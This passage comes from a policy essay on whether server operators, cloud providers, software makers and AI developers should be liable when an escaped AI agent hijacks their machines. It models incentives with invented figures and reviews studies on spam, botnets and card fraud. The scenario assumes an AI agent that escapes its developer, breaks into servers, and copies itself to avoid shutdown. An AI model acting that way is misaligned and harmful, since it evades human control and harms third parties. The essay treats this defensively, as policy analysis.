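The developer of the agent may also count as a manufacturer, since an AI model is software. The directive is less useful if the agent escaped from a research environment, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes a model's weights as part of its business might not qualify for that exclusion.

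Under Article 13, the manufacturer of a defective product that caused harm still owes the injured person the full amount if a third party's act or omission also contributed. The directive's recitals give the example of a third party that exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The maker of the portal therefore couldn't reduce the patient's damages by blaming the agent for the attack or the accounting firm for its delay. An injured person's own carelessness, such as ignoring an update, can reduce the damages, but the patient had nothing to install.

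California's AB 316 is more generous to defendants on this point because it lets them present evidence that someone else was at fault. Article 13 prevents the maker from using that argument only against the victim. It leaves national rules on contribution in place, so the maker could pay the patient and then sue the accounting firm for part of the cost. The firm would still have to be legally responsible for the patient's injury, which in most countries would depend on whether it had a duty to strangers to secure its server.

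## How liability would change what operators spend on security

The main economic case for giving operators a duty to strangers is that it would make them more careful. The accounting firm left its portal unfixed for two months, perhaps partly because an attack on a hospital costs the firm almost nothing. If the firm had expected to pay for the hospital's losses, it might have installed the fix in the first week.

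### The incentive argument

The argument has three premises:

1. An operator bears little of the harm that an intruder does to others from its computer, so it spends too little on security.
2. Liability makes the operator bear that harm.
3. An operator that bears the harm keeps spending on security for as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of harm.

If all three are true, liability leads operators to the efficient level of security, which minimizes the combined cost of precautions and remaining harm. That is usually less than perfect security, because the last few improvements can cost more than they save.

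In *Managing Online Security Risks*, the economist Varian (2000) applied this reasoning to the universities whose computers attackers had used to take down Yahoo. The universities found the takeovers a nuisance, but others bore most of the cost. Varian thought that some liability to third parties would give the universities a stronger reason to secure their networks.

The first premise has good support for ordinary hijackings. Chandler's *Liability for Botnet Attacks* explains that people who build botnets (networks of hijacked computers under remote control) design their software to disturb each computer's owner as little as possible. An owner who pays for better security mostly protects other people, and can still be harmed by attacks from their insecure computers. In one case Chandler describes, a businessman paid $1,000 for botnet attacks on his competitors, which cost the victims more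 than $2 million.

Even without liability, the operator of a GPU cluster has some reason to keep intruding AI agents out. If data-centre processors rent for $2 an hour each, an agent that occupies eight of them costs the operator $384 a day in lost rent, and customers may complain that the machines are slow. An accounting firm has less reason to act if an agent only relays traffic through its server, because that costs the firm almost nothing.

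A 2024 argument on LessWrong extends the reasoning to theft. If someone steals a gun from a shop and shoots people with it, the thief usually can't pay for the harm. If the shop isn't liable for the shooting, it will guard its guns about as well as another shop guards its laptops. Liability would give it a reason to spend more on locks, and it could insure itself and recover the cost through higher prices. Nobody can collect damages from an AI agent either. But unlike the gun shop, the accounting firm doesn't make its money from dangerous goods. It only wanted a client portal, and it has no buyers of dangerous goods to share the cost with.

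### A model with 1,000 servers

This example tests the premises with invented figures. Suppose there are 1,000 servers, each with a different operator, and completely securing one costs $20,000. An AI agent needs one insecure server, picks one at random, and uses it to do $50 million of harm.

Without liability, nobody spends anything and the victims lose $50 million. Now suppose the operator has to pay. If all 1,000 servers are insecure, each operator has a one in 1,000 chance of being the agent's host:

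expected liability = $50 million ÷ 1,000 = $50,000

Securing a server costs less than that, so operators start doing it. The risk to the others then rises because the agent has fewer servers to choose from. When only 100 servers remain insecure, each of their operators expects to pay $500,000. All 1,000 operators therefore secure their servers, spending $20 million in total and preventing $50 million of harm, as the incentive argument predicts. The weak-security and any-harm rules give the same result here because nothing can get into a fully secured server.

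The result depends on several assumptions, and it changes when they do.

| Assumption | Expected liability per domestic operator if nobody secures | Operators that secure | Total spending | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | None | $0 | $50 million |
| Operators always pay in full | $50,000 | All 1,000 | $20 million | $0 |
| Victims trace one attack in ten | $5,000 | None | $0 | $50 million |
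| Each operator has $15,000 | $15 | None | $0 | $50 million |
| One more insecure server is abroad, beyond the law | $49,950 | All 1,000 | $20 million | $50 million |
| As above, but the agent takes every insecure server and does $50,000 of harm from each | $50,000 | All 1,000 | $20 million | $50,000 |

If victims can trace only one attack in ten, an operator that leaves its server insecure expects to pay $5,000 in damages, which is less than securing it would cost. A court could in theory restore the incentive by multiplying damages by ten, from $50 million to $500 million, but few operators could pay that much.

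The third row also has a second stable outcome. If 800 operators have already secured their servers, the other 200 each expect to pay $25,000, so they will secure theirs too. The tipping point is 250 insecure servers. The same law can therefore lead to complete security or none, depending on what operators expect one another to do. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, found a similar pattern in a more general model, which they first developed for airlines. When the parties are identical, either everyone invests in protection or nobody does, for a wide range of costs and risks. If operators behave this way, a government might only need to get slightly more than 750 servers secured, by subsidy or regulation, and liability would lead the remaining operators to secure theirs.

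An operator with $15,000 won't spend $20,000 on security even if the agent is certain to choose its server. Liability can also give much richer operators too little reason to spend that much. When all 1,000 servers are insecure, an operator with $3 million has a one in 1,000 chance of losing it, so its expected loss is only $3,000. An operator would need more than $20 million for liability alone to give it a reason to be the first to secure its server.

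### When the agent uses another server

With the foreign server in the model, liability raises costs without reducing harm. Domestic operators spend $20 million on security, but the victims still lose $50 million because the agent uses the server abroad. This is displacement, in which an attacker moves from a secured computer to a less secure one and the total harm stays the same.

Each operator has acted sensibly, because spending $20,000 let it avoid an expected bill of $49,950. The third premise fails because an operator that bears the harm has a reason to keep the harm away from *its own* server, which may not protect the hospital. A single domestic operator that can't pay has the same effect as the foreign server. If 999 operators secure their servers and the operator that has only $15,000 doesn't, the agent uses the unsecured server, and the victims recover $15,000 of their $50 million.

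Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, imagine a similar case in which 199 countries have excellent internet security rules and one, which they call Estonia, has none. Criminals everywhere can then send their attacks through Estonia, and the authorities in the other countries can't trace them. Chandler reports some evidence that attackers do consider the law when choosing computers. Sellers of hijacked machines charged more for those in countries whose authorities seemed less likely to shut them down.

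Lichtman and Posner, two law professors at the University of Chicago, still think national rules are worthwhile. Internet providers in a country with good rules can spot suspicious traffic from abroad and limit the spread of malicious software at home. A group of large economies could also refuse traffic from countries with bad rules, and from any country that keeps accepting their traffic. That might put pressure on governments, but it would cut off many innocent people.

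The model also leaves out the extra work that displacement makes for the attacker. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, notes that almost any security measure makes an attack harder and so helps other users of the network. An agent that has to try 500 servers instead of five takes longer and makes more failed attempts that somebody might notice. How much this matters depends on how quickly the agent works. The incidents of 2026 and the replication tests suggest that capable agents can try many targets with little effort, so the benefit may be shrinking.

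Liability works much better when each additional server adds to the harm. In the last row of the table, the agent takes every insecure server it can find, so a domestic operator that spends $20,000 to secure its server prevents $50,000 of harm. The agent still does $50,000 of harm with the server abroad, but that server can't replace the 1,000 servers the agent has lost.

A flood of traffic is fairly close to this case, and so is an agent that runs copies of its model on many clusters to get more work done. A break-in at a hospital through a single relay is closer to the original version. An agent that stores copies of itself to avoid being shut down is somewhere in between, because the second copy makes it much harder to stop but the two-hundredth probably makes little difference.

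Far fewer machines can run a large model than can serve as a relay, so securing those that can run one would remove a larger share of the agent's options. However, one poorly secured cluster abroad could still be enough for the agent to make a first copy of itself.

### Operators that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how limited assets weaken the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 loss will treat it as a $30,000 loss, because that is all a court can take. They will take too little care, and may also take up a risky activity that isn't worth its full cost. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

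The problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the accounting firm has only $500,000, and a precaution that costs $4,000 a year would reduce the yearly chance of a $3 million loss to strangers from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent. The precaution would prevent $12,000 of expected harm a year, so the firm ought to take it.

Under the any-harm rule, the precaution reduces the firm's chance of losing its $500,000 by 0.4 percentage points. That is worth $2,000 to the firm, so it doesn't spend $4,000 on the precaution. Under the weak-security rule, if courts treat the precaution as part of reasonable care, a firm that takes it owes nothing. Avoiding the whole 1 per cent chance of losing $500,000 is worth $5,000, so the firm pays for the precaution.

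With these figures, a firm with less than $400,000 skips the precaution under either rule. A firm with between $400,000 and $1 million takes it only under the weak-security rule, and a firm with more than $1 million takes it under both. The weak-security rule therefore suits small businesses better, provided that courts set the standard sensibly and operators know what it is.

Some operators could make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. Lichtman and Posner describe taxi businesses that put each cab in a separate company, so that an injured pedestrian can collect only what that company owns. A business could do the same with its servers. Lichtman and Posner think that courts should be suspicious of such arrangements and that they accept them far too often. The law could respond by counting all the computers under common control as one operation.

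Lichtman and Posner are more optimistic about people whose careless security helps an attack spread. They see no reason to think such people couldn't pay, because an ordinary user contributes only a small part of the total loss. This argument is reasonable for a computer virus that infects a million machines, but if an AI agent uses one small server to do $3 million of harm, the server operator's share could be the whole amount.

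### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

Even an operator that can pay damages may be the wrong party to hold liable. Economists often recommend placing liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Varian applies a version of this principle to cash machine fraud, a risk that banks can manage better than their customers can. Varian considers it pointless to hold the average home computer user liable, because that user is "essentially clueless" about preventing a takeover, and prefers to hold the network operator liable.

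Whom the law holds liable matters less if the parties can easily bargain. If the law made the cloud provider liable, the provider could require tenants to install fixes within 14 days and charge more to those that refused. If the law made the tenant liable, the tenant could pay the provider to install the fixes. But Lichtman and Posner explain that such bargains work only when contracts are easy to make and the direct wrongdoer is within reach of the law and able to pay. An agent that broke in has no contract with anyone, and the hospital had no chance to negotiate with the accounting firm. The law therefore has to choose a starting point, and there are four main candidates.

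The operator controls the cheapest precautions on its own machine, such as passwords, prompt updates and login controls. It may also be the only party able to switch off a server it has forgotten about. It is poorly placed to prevent flaws in software it bought, because it usually can't examine the code.

The software maker can fix a flaw once for all its customers. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same portal, and a $100,000 security review would have found the flaw before release. If each firm instead spends $600 on an urgent update, together they spend $600,000, and those slow to update remain exposed. Lawfare's *Bad Code* argues that it is unreasonable to leave all such costs with users when one flaw can compromise countless computers.

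Once a fix exists, the case for liability shifts back towards the operator, unless the maker can install the fix automatically. Lichtman and Posner suggest that Microsoft could have gone as far as blocking internet access for computers whose software was more than ten days out of date. However, in a 2011 model of software security, Terrence August and Tunay Tunca found that holding makers liable for damage from attacks did not improve social welfare in the short run.

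Cloud providers are in much the same position as the internet service providers that Lichtman, Posner and Chandler consider. Chandler lists measures such as scanning customers' computers, enforcing updates, cutting off infected machines and checking outgoing traffic for false source addresses. A provider that adopts expensive measures alone may lose price-sensitive customers to a cheaper rival, but liability would put all domestic providers under the same pressure to adopt them.

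Chandler prefers tools that monitor outgoing traffic to ones that intrude on customers' computers. Monitoring detects a flood of traffic more easily than a quiet break-in, so the case for making ISPs responsible for botnets is stronger than the case for making cloud providers responsible for everything an AI agent does from a tenant's server.

**The developer** is the only party that can keep the agent off every server in the model, including the one abroad, by preventing its escape. Containment that cost less than $20 million would be cheaper and more effective than securing 1,000 servers. According to Axios, liability also gives a company a reason to look for dangers and build protections before it releases a powerful system. Developer liability doesn't help if nobody can identify the developer.

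The best choice also depends on the size of the harm. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* would leave small damages with the person who intentionally causes them. When someone uses a product to do harm far beyond their wealth, its maker or seller would be responsible for most of the damages. An untethered agent has no wealth, so by this reasoning someone else is always liable. The developer is the nearest equivalent of the maker, and the accounting firm neither made nor sold anything the agent used.

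Liability can be shared. Lichtman and Posner want users and ISPs each to be responsible for the precautions they can take most cheaply, and businesses and universities with enough money to pay would be liable along with their providers. For the hospital attack, that would mean asking whether the portal's maker tested it properly, whether the firm installed the fix and whether the provider acted on the complaint. Three sets of experts would be expensive, and might cost more than the claim is worth if the loss is only $100,000.

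### Hiding a takeover

Liability might make operators secure their servers but also keep quiet when the security fails. Suppose the accounting firm finds the agent before the hospital does. If the firm reports it, the hospital learns whom to sue, but if the firm wipes the server, it destroys its logs and the hospital may never trace the attack. Other operators then lose a warning that could help them find copies of the agent. The test by Air and colleagues suggests that a delay of a few hours could matter.

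One response is to reduce the damages for operators that report promptly. The reduction has to be large to work. Let H be the full damages, *p* the chance that the victim traces a silent operator, and *s* the share that an operator still owes after reporting. Reporting is cheaper only if:

s × H < p × H, or s < p

If victims trace one in ten operators that stay silent about a takeover, reporting saves an operator money on average only if it then owes less than 10 per cent of the damages. But a discount that large would undermine the incentive to spend on security. In the 1,000-server model, an operator that planned to report any takeover would expect to pay less than $5,000, so it would not spend $20,000 to prevent one.

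In theory, a penalty for concealment can solve this problem. If a court multiplies the damages by *m* when an operator has hidden a takeover, reporting costs the operator less than hiding when s < p × m, where s is the share of damages it owes if it reports and p is the chance that the victim traces the attack to it. Suppose an operator owes half the damages if it reports, and six times the damages if it hides the takeover and is traced, which has a 10% chance of happening. After a $50 million attack, reporting costs $25 million and hiding costs an expected $30 million, so the operator reports. If the chance of such an attack is 1 in 1,000, the operator's expected liability beforehand is $25,000, which is still enough to make it spend $20,000 on security.

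These figures assume that the operator could pay $300 million for hiding the attack. Few operators could, so a legislature might need other penalties for deliberate concealment, such as prosecution or the loss of a professional licence. These penalties would have to apply only to operators that knew about the takeover. Otherwise, a schoolteacher who reinstalled a slow server without realising why it was slow might face the same penalty as a company that destroyed evidence.

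Lichtman and Posner discuss a milder version of the problem, in which ISPs keep fewer records so that nobody can prove what went wrong. They suggest requiring the ISP to prove that it took adequate precautions, or treating the failure to keep adequate records as a wrong in itself. Either rule would remove much of the benefit of deleting logs. A record-keeping rule for small operators would have to be very simple, such as having the hosting service automatically keep connection records for 90 days.

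### Small and volunteer operators

The schoolteacher with the chemistry wiki might take it offline to avoid liability. That could be the right result if nobody reads it, but it would be a loss if hundreds of students still use it. She might take it down even then, because she bears the risk and the students get most of the benefit.

Lichtman and Posner answer this sort of objection by arguing that if an activity benefits other people, the government should subsidise it and leave the duty of care in place. Restaurants, for example, bring customers to neighbouring businesses, but no city exempts them from health inspections for that reason. For small websites, the subsidy could be free security scanning or free hosting with automatic updates. Money would be less useful, because the teacher's main difficulty is knowing what to buy.

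A cap on damages would protect an operator from financial ruin, but it would also weaken her incentive to spend on security. An operator whose liability is capped at $10,000 has the same reason to be careful as one whose total assets are $10,000. If she couldn't pay more than the cap anyway, it would cost victims very little. The cap should depend on all the computers an operator controls, because otherwise larger businesses would divide their servers among companies that each qualified for the cap.

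A legislature could instead impose greater duties on operators with more compute, as Heverly proposed for denial-of-service attacks. But in the 1,000-server model, if the law exempts 300 small servers, the other 700 operators spend $14 million and the agent uses an exempt server. The exemption has the same effect as the lack of a law in the imaginary Estonia.

That objection applies to an agent that needs only a relay. An agent needs a cluster to run a full copy of a large model, so exempting the teacher's server doesn't give it another place to run one. Scaling duties to compute is therefore a sensible way to make it harder for an agent to run copies of itself, but a weak way to prevent ordinary break-ins.

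Small operators could also pay a hosting company that can do the work for less. If the company can secure 1,000 small websites for $200,000, it needs to charge each of them only $200. It then administers the servers and becomes the operator, and it is more likely to have money and insurance. But the market would favour large companies. Chandler notes that small ISPs lack the economies of scale to bear the cost of extra precautions, and the same is probably true of small hosts. More websites would then depend on the same few systems, so a single flaw could expose many of them.

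### What insurers could check and exclude

Insurance could make operators with few assets behave as though they had more. Suppose the law required every operator in the 1,000-server model to have $50 million of liability cover. Leaving aside its own costs, an insurer that could tell whether a server was secure would charge about $50,000 for an insecure one and almost nothing for a secure one. The operator with $15,000 couldn't afford the higher premium, so it would have to secure its server, or in practice it might have to close.

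Operators might not buy liability insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys full cover for a $100,000 loss spends 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay. Under a negligence rule, nobody in his basic model buys insurance, because taking proper care is cheaper and means they owe nothing. Some cautious people might still buy it if they were unsure what a court would consider negligent, as operators often would be.

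*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) finds that compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful when insurers can observe their precautions and less careful when insurers can't. If insurers can't, requiring operators to own a minimum amount of assets may be better, although that can shut out people whose activity is worthwhile.

Insurers can partly observe an operator's computer security. An insurer can scan the operator's public addresses for services that require no login and for software with known flaws. With permission, it can automatically check how long the operator takes to install fixes, whether administrators need a second proof of identity, which outside addresses a server can contact and whether the logs are intact. Varian imagined insurers offering a lower price to customers who install fixes within two weeks, as they do for office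 buildings with sprinklers. An insurer checking for this would have found the accounting firm's two-month delay.

An insurer has a harder time knowing whether someone reads the alerts, or whether an employee will enter a password on a fake website. It also learns little from a scan in January about a server that the operator sets up in March. For these risks, the insurer could make the operator pay the first part of any loss, so that the operator still has a reason to be careful.

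Insurers would also worry about many claims arriving together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a $3 million loss. Claims would average $3 million a year. If the losses are independent, there will be more than five claims less than once every 1,000 years on average, so $15 million will nearly always cover a year's claims. But if all 1,000 operators use the same portal and an agent attacks them all through one flaw, there could be no claims for centuries and then $3 billion of claims in a week. The average is the same, but the insurer would need 200 times as much money available.

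Lichtman and Posner report that insurers were refusing in 2003 to provide substantial cover against viruses and worms for this reason. An insurer covering AI takeovers might limit its total payments for any one flaw or any one agent. It might also exclude operators that left a known flaw open for more than an agreed period, attacks by foreign governments, and harm that continued after the operator learned of it. Each exclusion would help keep premiums down but would leave some victims' losses uninsured. If the policy excluded flaws left open for more than 30 days, the accounting firm would have no cover for the hospital's losses, and the hospital could collect only from the firm's own assets.

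## Evidence on whether liability makes computers more secure

No country is known to have tried operator liability, so there is no direct evidence on whether it would improve security. Researchers have studied other pressures on operators, such as bad publicity, disconnection, breach-notification laws and responsibility for card fraud. The studies closest to the hospital's case are about computers that mainly harm people other than their owners.

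### Publishing which organisations send spam

According to *Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2015), more than 90 per cent of outgoing spam comes from botnets. An organisation that sends a lot of spam therefore probably has intruders on its computers. The recipients bear much of the cost of that spam.

In early 2014 the researchers ran a randomised trial on 7,919 American organisations. They left one third alone. They emailed another third a private report on how much spam the organisation was sending, which addresses it came from and the organisation's rank in its industry. The remaining third got the same report, with a warning that anyone could look up the results on a public website. Organisations in the last two groups each received two emails, two months apart.

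Neither kind of report had a statistically significant effect on spam across all the organisations. When the researchers looked separately at the heaviest spammers, roughly the top quarter, they found that public reports cut spam by about 25 per cent relative to comparable organisations in the control group, although the margin of error runs from about 4 to 41 per cent. Private reports made no clear difference over the full six months, though there were weak signs of an effect just after the emails went out.

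*How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016), the published version of the study, also finds an effect among the original large spammers. In *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, Brooks puts the reduction at a third and reports that service and technology companies responded most.

This gives some support to the incentive argument. The organisations that sent the most spam did little when they were told privately about the problem, and more when their customers could also find out. An accounting firm that would have to pay a hospital's losses might likewise do more to secure its computers. But the effect appeared only in a subgroup whose problems were unusually visible. Liability is also supposed to influence operators whose servers have never attacked anyone, and who therefore have no bad ranking to be ashamed of.

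Less spam doesn't always mean better security, because an organisation can block outgoing mail and leave the intruder in place. The trial also measured only what each organisation sent, so it can't show whether the spammers moved to somebody else's computers. If they moved to organisations in the control group, the comparison would overstate the benefit.

Tang and Whinston (2020), in *Do Reputational Sanctions Deter Negligence in Information Security Management?*, studied a website that named the ten largest senders of spam in each of four countries. Spam fell, including from organisations the site had not named. This matters for liability because a lawsuit is a far stronger deterrent if it also influences operators that nobody has sued. However, the study was a quasi-experiment, so the countries may have differed in ways unrelated to the website.

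### Infected machines at internet providers

A legislature might improve security more by putting pressure on internet providers than on their customers. Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, analysed 138 million internet addresses that had sent spam to a trap between 2005 and 2008. Ten providers accounted for about 30 per cent of them, and 50 accounted for more than half. A regulator could plausibly deal with 50 companies, whereas suing millions of their customers would be impractical.

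Providers also seem to have some control over the problem. The Internet Governance Project's *New OECD Study on Role of ISPs in Fighting Infected Machines* (2010), a summary of the same research, reports that the number of infected machines can differ tenfold between providers in similar conditions. Each provider's performance stayed fairly stable even though attacks changed quickly. Large providers did slightly better for their size than small ones.

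Many providers did very little. Van Eeten and colleagues describe one with more than four million customers that contacted about 1,000 of them a month about infections. If only 1 per cent of its customers had infected machines, that would be more than 40,000 people. The paper also mentions a 2008 proposal by Anderson and other researchers that closely resembles the notice rule. It would make providers liable for infected machines and charge fixed damages to those that were slow to act on requests to remove them.

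Evidence that government policy made a difference is weaker. In a simple comparison, providers in countries that had joined the London Action Plan, an international agreement on fighting spam, had on average 12 per cent fewer infections. The result changed with the statistical model, and membership may only indicate which governments already cared about security. Van Eeten and colleagues describe their evidence on policy as limited.

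Several governments went further and set up national clean-up schemes. In Germany, a centre notified people of infections through their internet providers and offered free removal tools and telephone support. To test whether such schemes worked, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015, *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*) tracked infections by Conficker, a worm that spread through a flaw in Windows from late 2008. Its creators soon lost control of the infected machines, so the later decline in infections mostly reflects people cleaning or replacing their computers.

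The researchers followed infections in 62 countries for almost six years. In the typical country, the number of infected machines fell by 37 per cent a year. Countries with national schemes did not do detectably better than the others (p = 0.54). Only a few countries had such schemes, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit, but it should have shown a large one.

Providers may have ignored Conficker because it was no longer doing anything. That would have been short-sighted, since a machine infected with Conficker was also open to other intruders. About 15 per cent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous program, also appeared in the Conficker records, although shared and changing addresses make that figure uncertain. If providers did ignore the worm, the schemes failed partly because they gave providers information without a reason to act on it.

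Conficker hit some countries harder than others. General technological development and use of unlicensed software explained 78 per cent of that variation, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Users of unlicensed software often switch off automatic updates. Asghari and colleagues therefore favour installing security updates by default, including on unlicensed copies. For the accounting firm, a portal that updated itself might have prevented the attack more reliably than the prospect of a lawsuit.

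### Disconnecting customers and sending notices

The strongest results come from *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), a study conducted with a European internet provider. Some of the provider's customers had devices infected with Mirai, a program that takes over cameras, recorders and other small devices and uses them to attack other people. The provider quarantined some of these customers, limiting them to 41 approved websites. If they tried to visit any other site, they saw a page explaining the infection and how to remove it.

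A second study at the same kind of provider, *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), followed 1,688 customers who were running services that answer a short request with a long reply. An attacker can misuse such a service without infecting the machine, by sending a request with a forged return address so that the long reply goes to the victim. The owner suffers little from this, so the incentive problem is much like the accounting firm's.

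| Action by the provider | Customers with Mirai infections | Customers with misusable services |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and notice | 92% clean within 14 days | 87% fixed |
| Email only | No better than no notice | 76% fixed |
| No notice | 58–74% clean | More than half fixed |

The Mirai figures come from 220 customers and combine a trial with earlier observations. The 58–74 per cent range also includes results from two other networks. In the second study, the provider sent notices on only one day a week and worked through a randomly ordered list, so who got which treatment was largely random.

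Quarantine produced better results than doing nothing, by roughly 20 to 35 percentage points. It would look far more effective without the comparison in the last row, because some problems disappear on their own. Restarting a device can remove Mirai, and a vulnerable service may vanish from a scan because somebody switched it off.

The customers didn't need much expertise to clean up their devices. Some ran anti-virus software on a PC to deal with an infected camera, yet their infections mostly went away, and only 5 per cent of those who had cleaned up became infected again within five months. This weakens the argument that pressuring ordinary operators is pointless because they don't understand security. However, 16 per cent of those who received a notice about a service that others could misuse refused to fix it, because they didn't want to change how they used their device.

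Çetin and colleagues describe the success rates in earlier randomised trials as ranging from "modest to abysmal", whether researchers contacted operators by email, through national response teams or by phone. Messages often went to dead addresses or spam folders, and many people who read them did nothing.

There are exceptions. A 2013 campaign reduced the number of internet time servers that attackers could misuse in this way by more than 92 per cent in three months, although it had no control group. In 2014, Durumeric and colleagues emailed the operators of servers with Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software. Their paper, *The Matter of Heartbleed*, reports that 39.5 per cent of the operators they notified fixed it in just over a week, against 26.8 per cent of those they had not yet notified. Both campaigns concerned flaws that were already widely publicised.

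These results suggest that the hospital's message to the cloud provider would achieve much more if the provider disconnected the firm's virtual machine than if it forwarded an email. The comparison is limited because almost all the customers in these studies were households, and only 0.22 per cent of the infected addresses in the researchers' worldwide Mirai data were at hosting companies. An agent can also copy itself across four countries in an afternoon, which makes fourteen days a long time to wait.

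### Breach laws and lawsuits

Laws that require organisations to report data breaches make poor security more expensive without directly making anyone liable, because an organisation that suffers a breach has to pay for notification letters, answer angry customers and perhaps face lawsuits. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared American states before and after they adopted such laws, using reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

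That is a small effect, and better security may not account for all of it. People who receive a letter can close an account or check their bank statements, which reduces identity theft even if the organisation changes nothing. The hospital had no similar chance to protect itself before the attack from the accounting firm's server.

Kesari's later study, *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2022), found that giving individuals a right to sue had only a small effect on reports of identity theft, as did a basic duty to inform consumers. Requiring organisations to notify a state regulator reduced reports by about 10 per cent, while requiring notice even of low-risk breaches appeared to increase them by 4 per cent. Bisogni and Asghari's *More Than a Suspect* (2020), which used data from 2005 to 2017, also found that notification laws reduced identity theft only slightly.

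Of these studies, Kesari's comes closest to testing private liability, and its result counts against relying on lawsuits alone. But breach victims often struggle to show which breach led to a particular theft, or that they lost money at all. A hospital with $3 million of documented losses and the internet address the attack came from would have a better case, so operators might take the threat of a lawsuit more seriously.

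Studies of lawsuits provide more evidence about whom people sue than about what happens to security afterwards. *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, 2014) examined more than 230 federal lawsuits. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. If the offer itself reduces the chance of a lawsuit, a company can lower its legal risk after a breach without making another breach less likely.

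Comparing a company's security before and after a lawsuit or fine is a weak test of whether liability improves security. Lawsuits and fines tend to follow unusually bad breaches, so the company's record would probably improve somewhat anyway. The company may also have made changes because of the breach itself. A good study would compare similar companies that faced different legal risks for reasons unrelated to their security.

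### Moving the cost of card fraud

Payment cards are the clearest example of liability changing security. Before October 2015, the bank that issued an American card usually bore the loss when somebody used a counterfeit copy in a shop. The card networks then changed their rules so that the loss generally fell on the shop's side of the transaction if the card had a chip and the shop's terminal couldn't read chips.

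Many shops installed chip terminals. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at those shops was 87 per cent lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. The new rule was not the only cause, because Visa had promoted the change and banks were issuing chip cards at the same time. Still, a fall that large is hard to explain unless the terminals worked, and the threat of fraud losses gave shops a reason to buy them.

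Fraudsters could also switch to online purchases, where a chip offers no protection. According to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018), in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud therefore rose by about $400 million. Online shopping was growing anyway, so some of the increase would have happened without the new rule, but the pattern looks a lot like displacement.

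The card rule was also much easier to apply than operator liability would be. Shops knew exactly which device to buy, and the payment system could identify which side had failed to use it and assign the loss without a trial. Losses were regular enough for a shop to notice. The accounting firm may never see an attack launched from its server, and if it does, lawyers could argue for years about whether the firm had been careless.

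*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) compares American banks, which had to refund a disputed cash machine withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating, with British banks, which could more easily blame the customer. The British banks became careless, and a wave of fraud followed. Two countries are too few to prove much, but the comparison is consistent with the idea that operators take more care when they bear the losses. It supports liability for a cloud provider at least as well as liability for its tenant.

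### What insurers have achieved

Insurance might give liability some of the clarity that the card rule had, because operators would face a yearly premium and a list of precautions instead of a small chance of a lawsuit. Sophos, a security company, surveyed 5,000 technology professionals in 14 countries for *Cyber Insurance and Cyber Defenses 2024*. Among organisations with cover, 97 per cent said they had improved their defences to help their insurance position, and about three-quarters of those said the improvements had let them get cover they couldn't have got otherwise.

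These figures suggest that insurers can get customers to spend money, but they don't establish that the spending worked, because the survey relied on respondents' own accounts and Sophos sells the kind of products they were buying. Insurers' claims data are more useful. Coalition, an insurer that scans its customers' public addresses, reported in its *2024 Cyber Claims Report* that businesses with a particular Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim. However, those businesses may also be careless in other ways, so removing the device might not cut their risk by nearly that much.

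Most of this experience comes from policies that cover customers' own losses, especially from ransomware. An insurer selling such a policy will insist on good backups, which help the accounting firm recover quickly but don't protect the hospital. If the policy also had to cover harm to others, the insurer would have more reason to ask which outside addresses the server could contact.

### The case for scepticism

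Fryer, Moore and Chown were sceptical about the whole approach in *On the Viability of Using Liability to Incentivise Internet Security* (2013). Some of the difficulty applies to every legal response to cybercrime. *The Public Health Analogy in Web Security* (Fryer, 2016) makes much the same point as Lichtman and Posner about a single country without effective enforcement, and adds that attacks are easy to automate.

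The findings above only partly answer the usual doubts about liability, one of which is that operators lack knowledge, not motivation. In the spam trial, private information had little effect on the heaviest offenders and publicity had more, which suggests that motivation was the larger problem for them. The quarantine studies found that people could fix a problem without understanding it well. But in both cases, people had been told that they had a problem. Liability would mostly have to work on operators that have received no warning, and the findings provide little evidence about them.

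Liability may also fail to improve security because there are too many careless operators to sue. This is less of a problem if the law targets providers, since infected machines are concentrated at 50 of them. The problem remains for a rule aimed at tenants, who are numerous and often poor. The weak-security rule would probably be enforced mainly against operators with money, who may already have better security.

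The strongest remaining objection is displacement, meaning that attackers move from secured computers to less secure ones. None of the studies of spam or infected machines could track such moves, so their results could reflect either a real reduction in harm or displacement. The card figures show that displacement is a serious possibility. They are also a clear counterexample to any claim that financial responsibility never changes what people spend on security.

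### Liability compared with the alternatives

Quarantine has better evidence than liability, largely because customers feel the effect at once and can end it by fixing the problem, whereas a negligence judgment comes long after the attack, if at all. If an AI agent is already on the accounting firm's server, disconnecting the server also protects the hospital directly, whatever the firm's incentives are.

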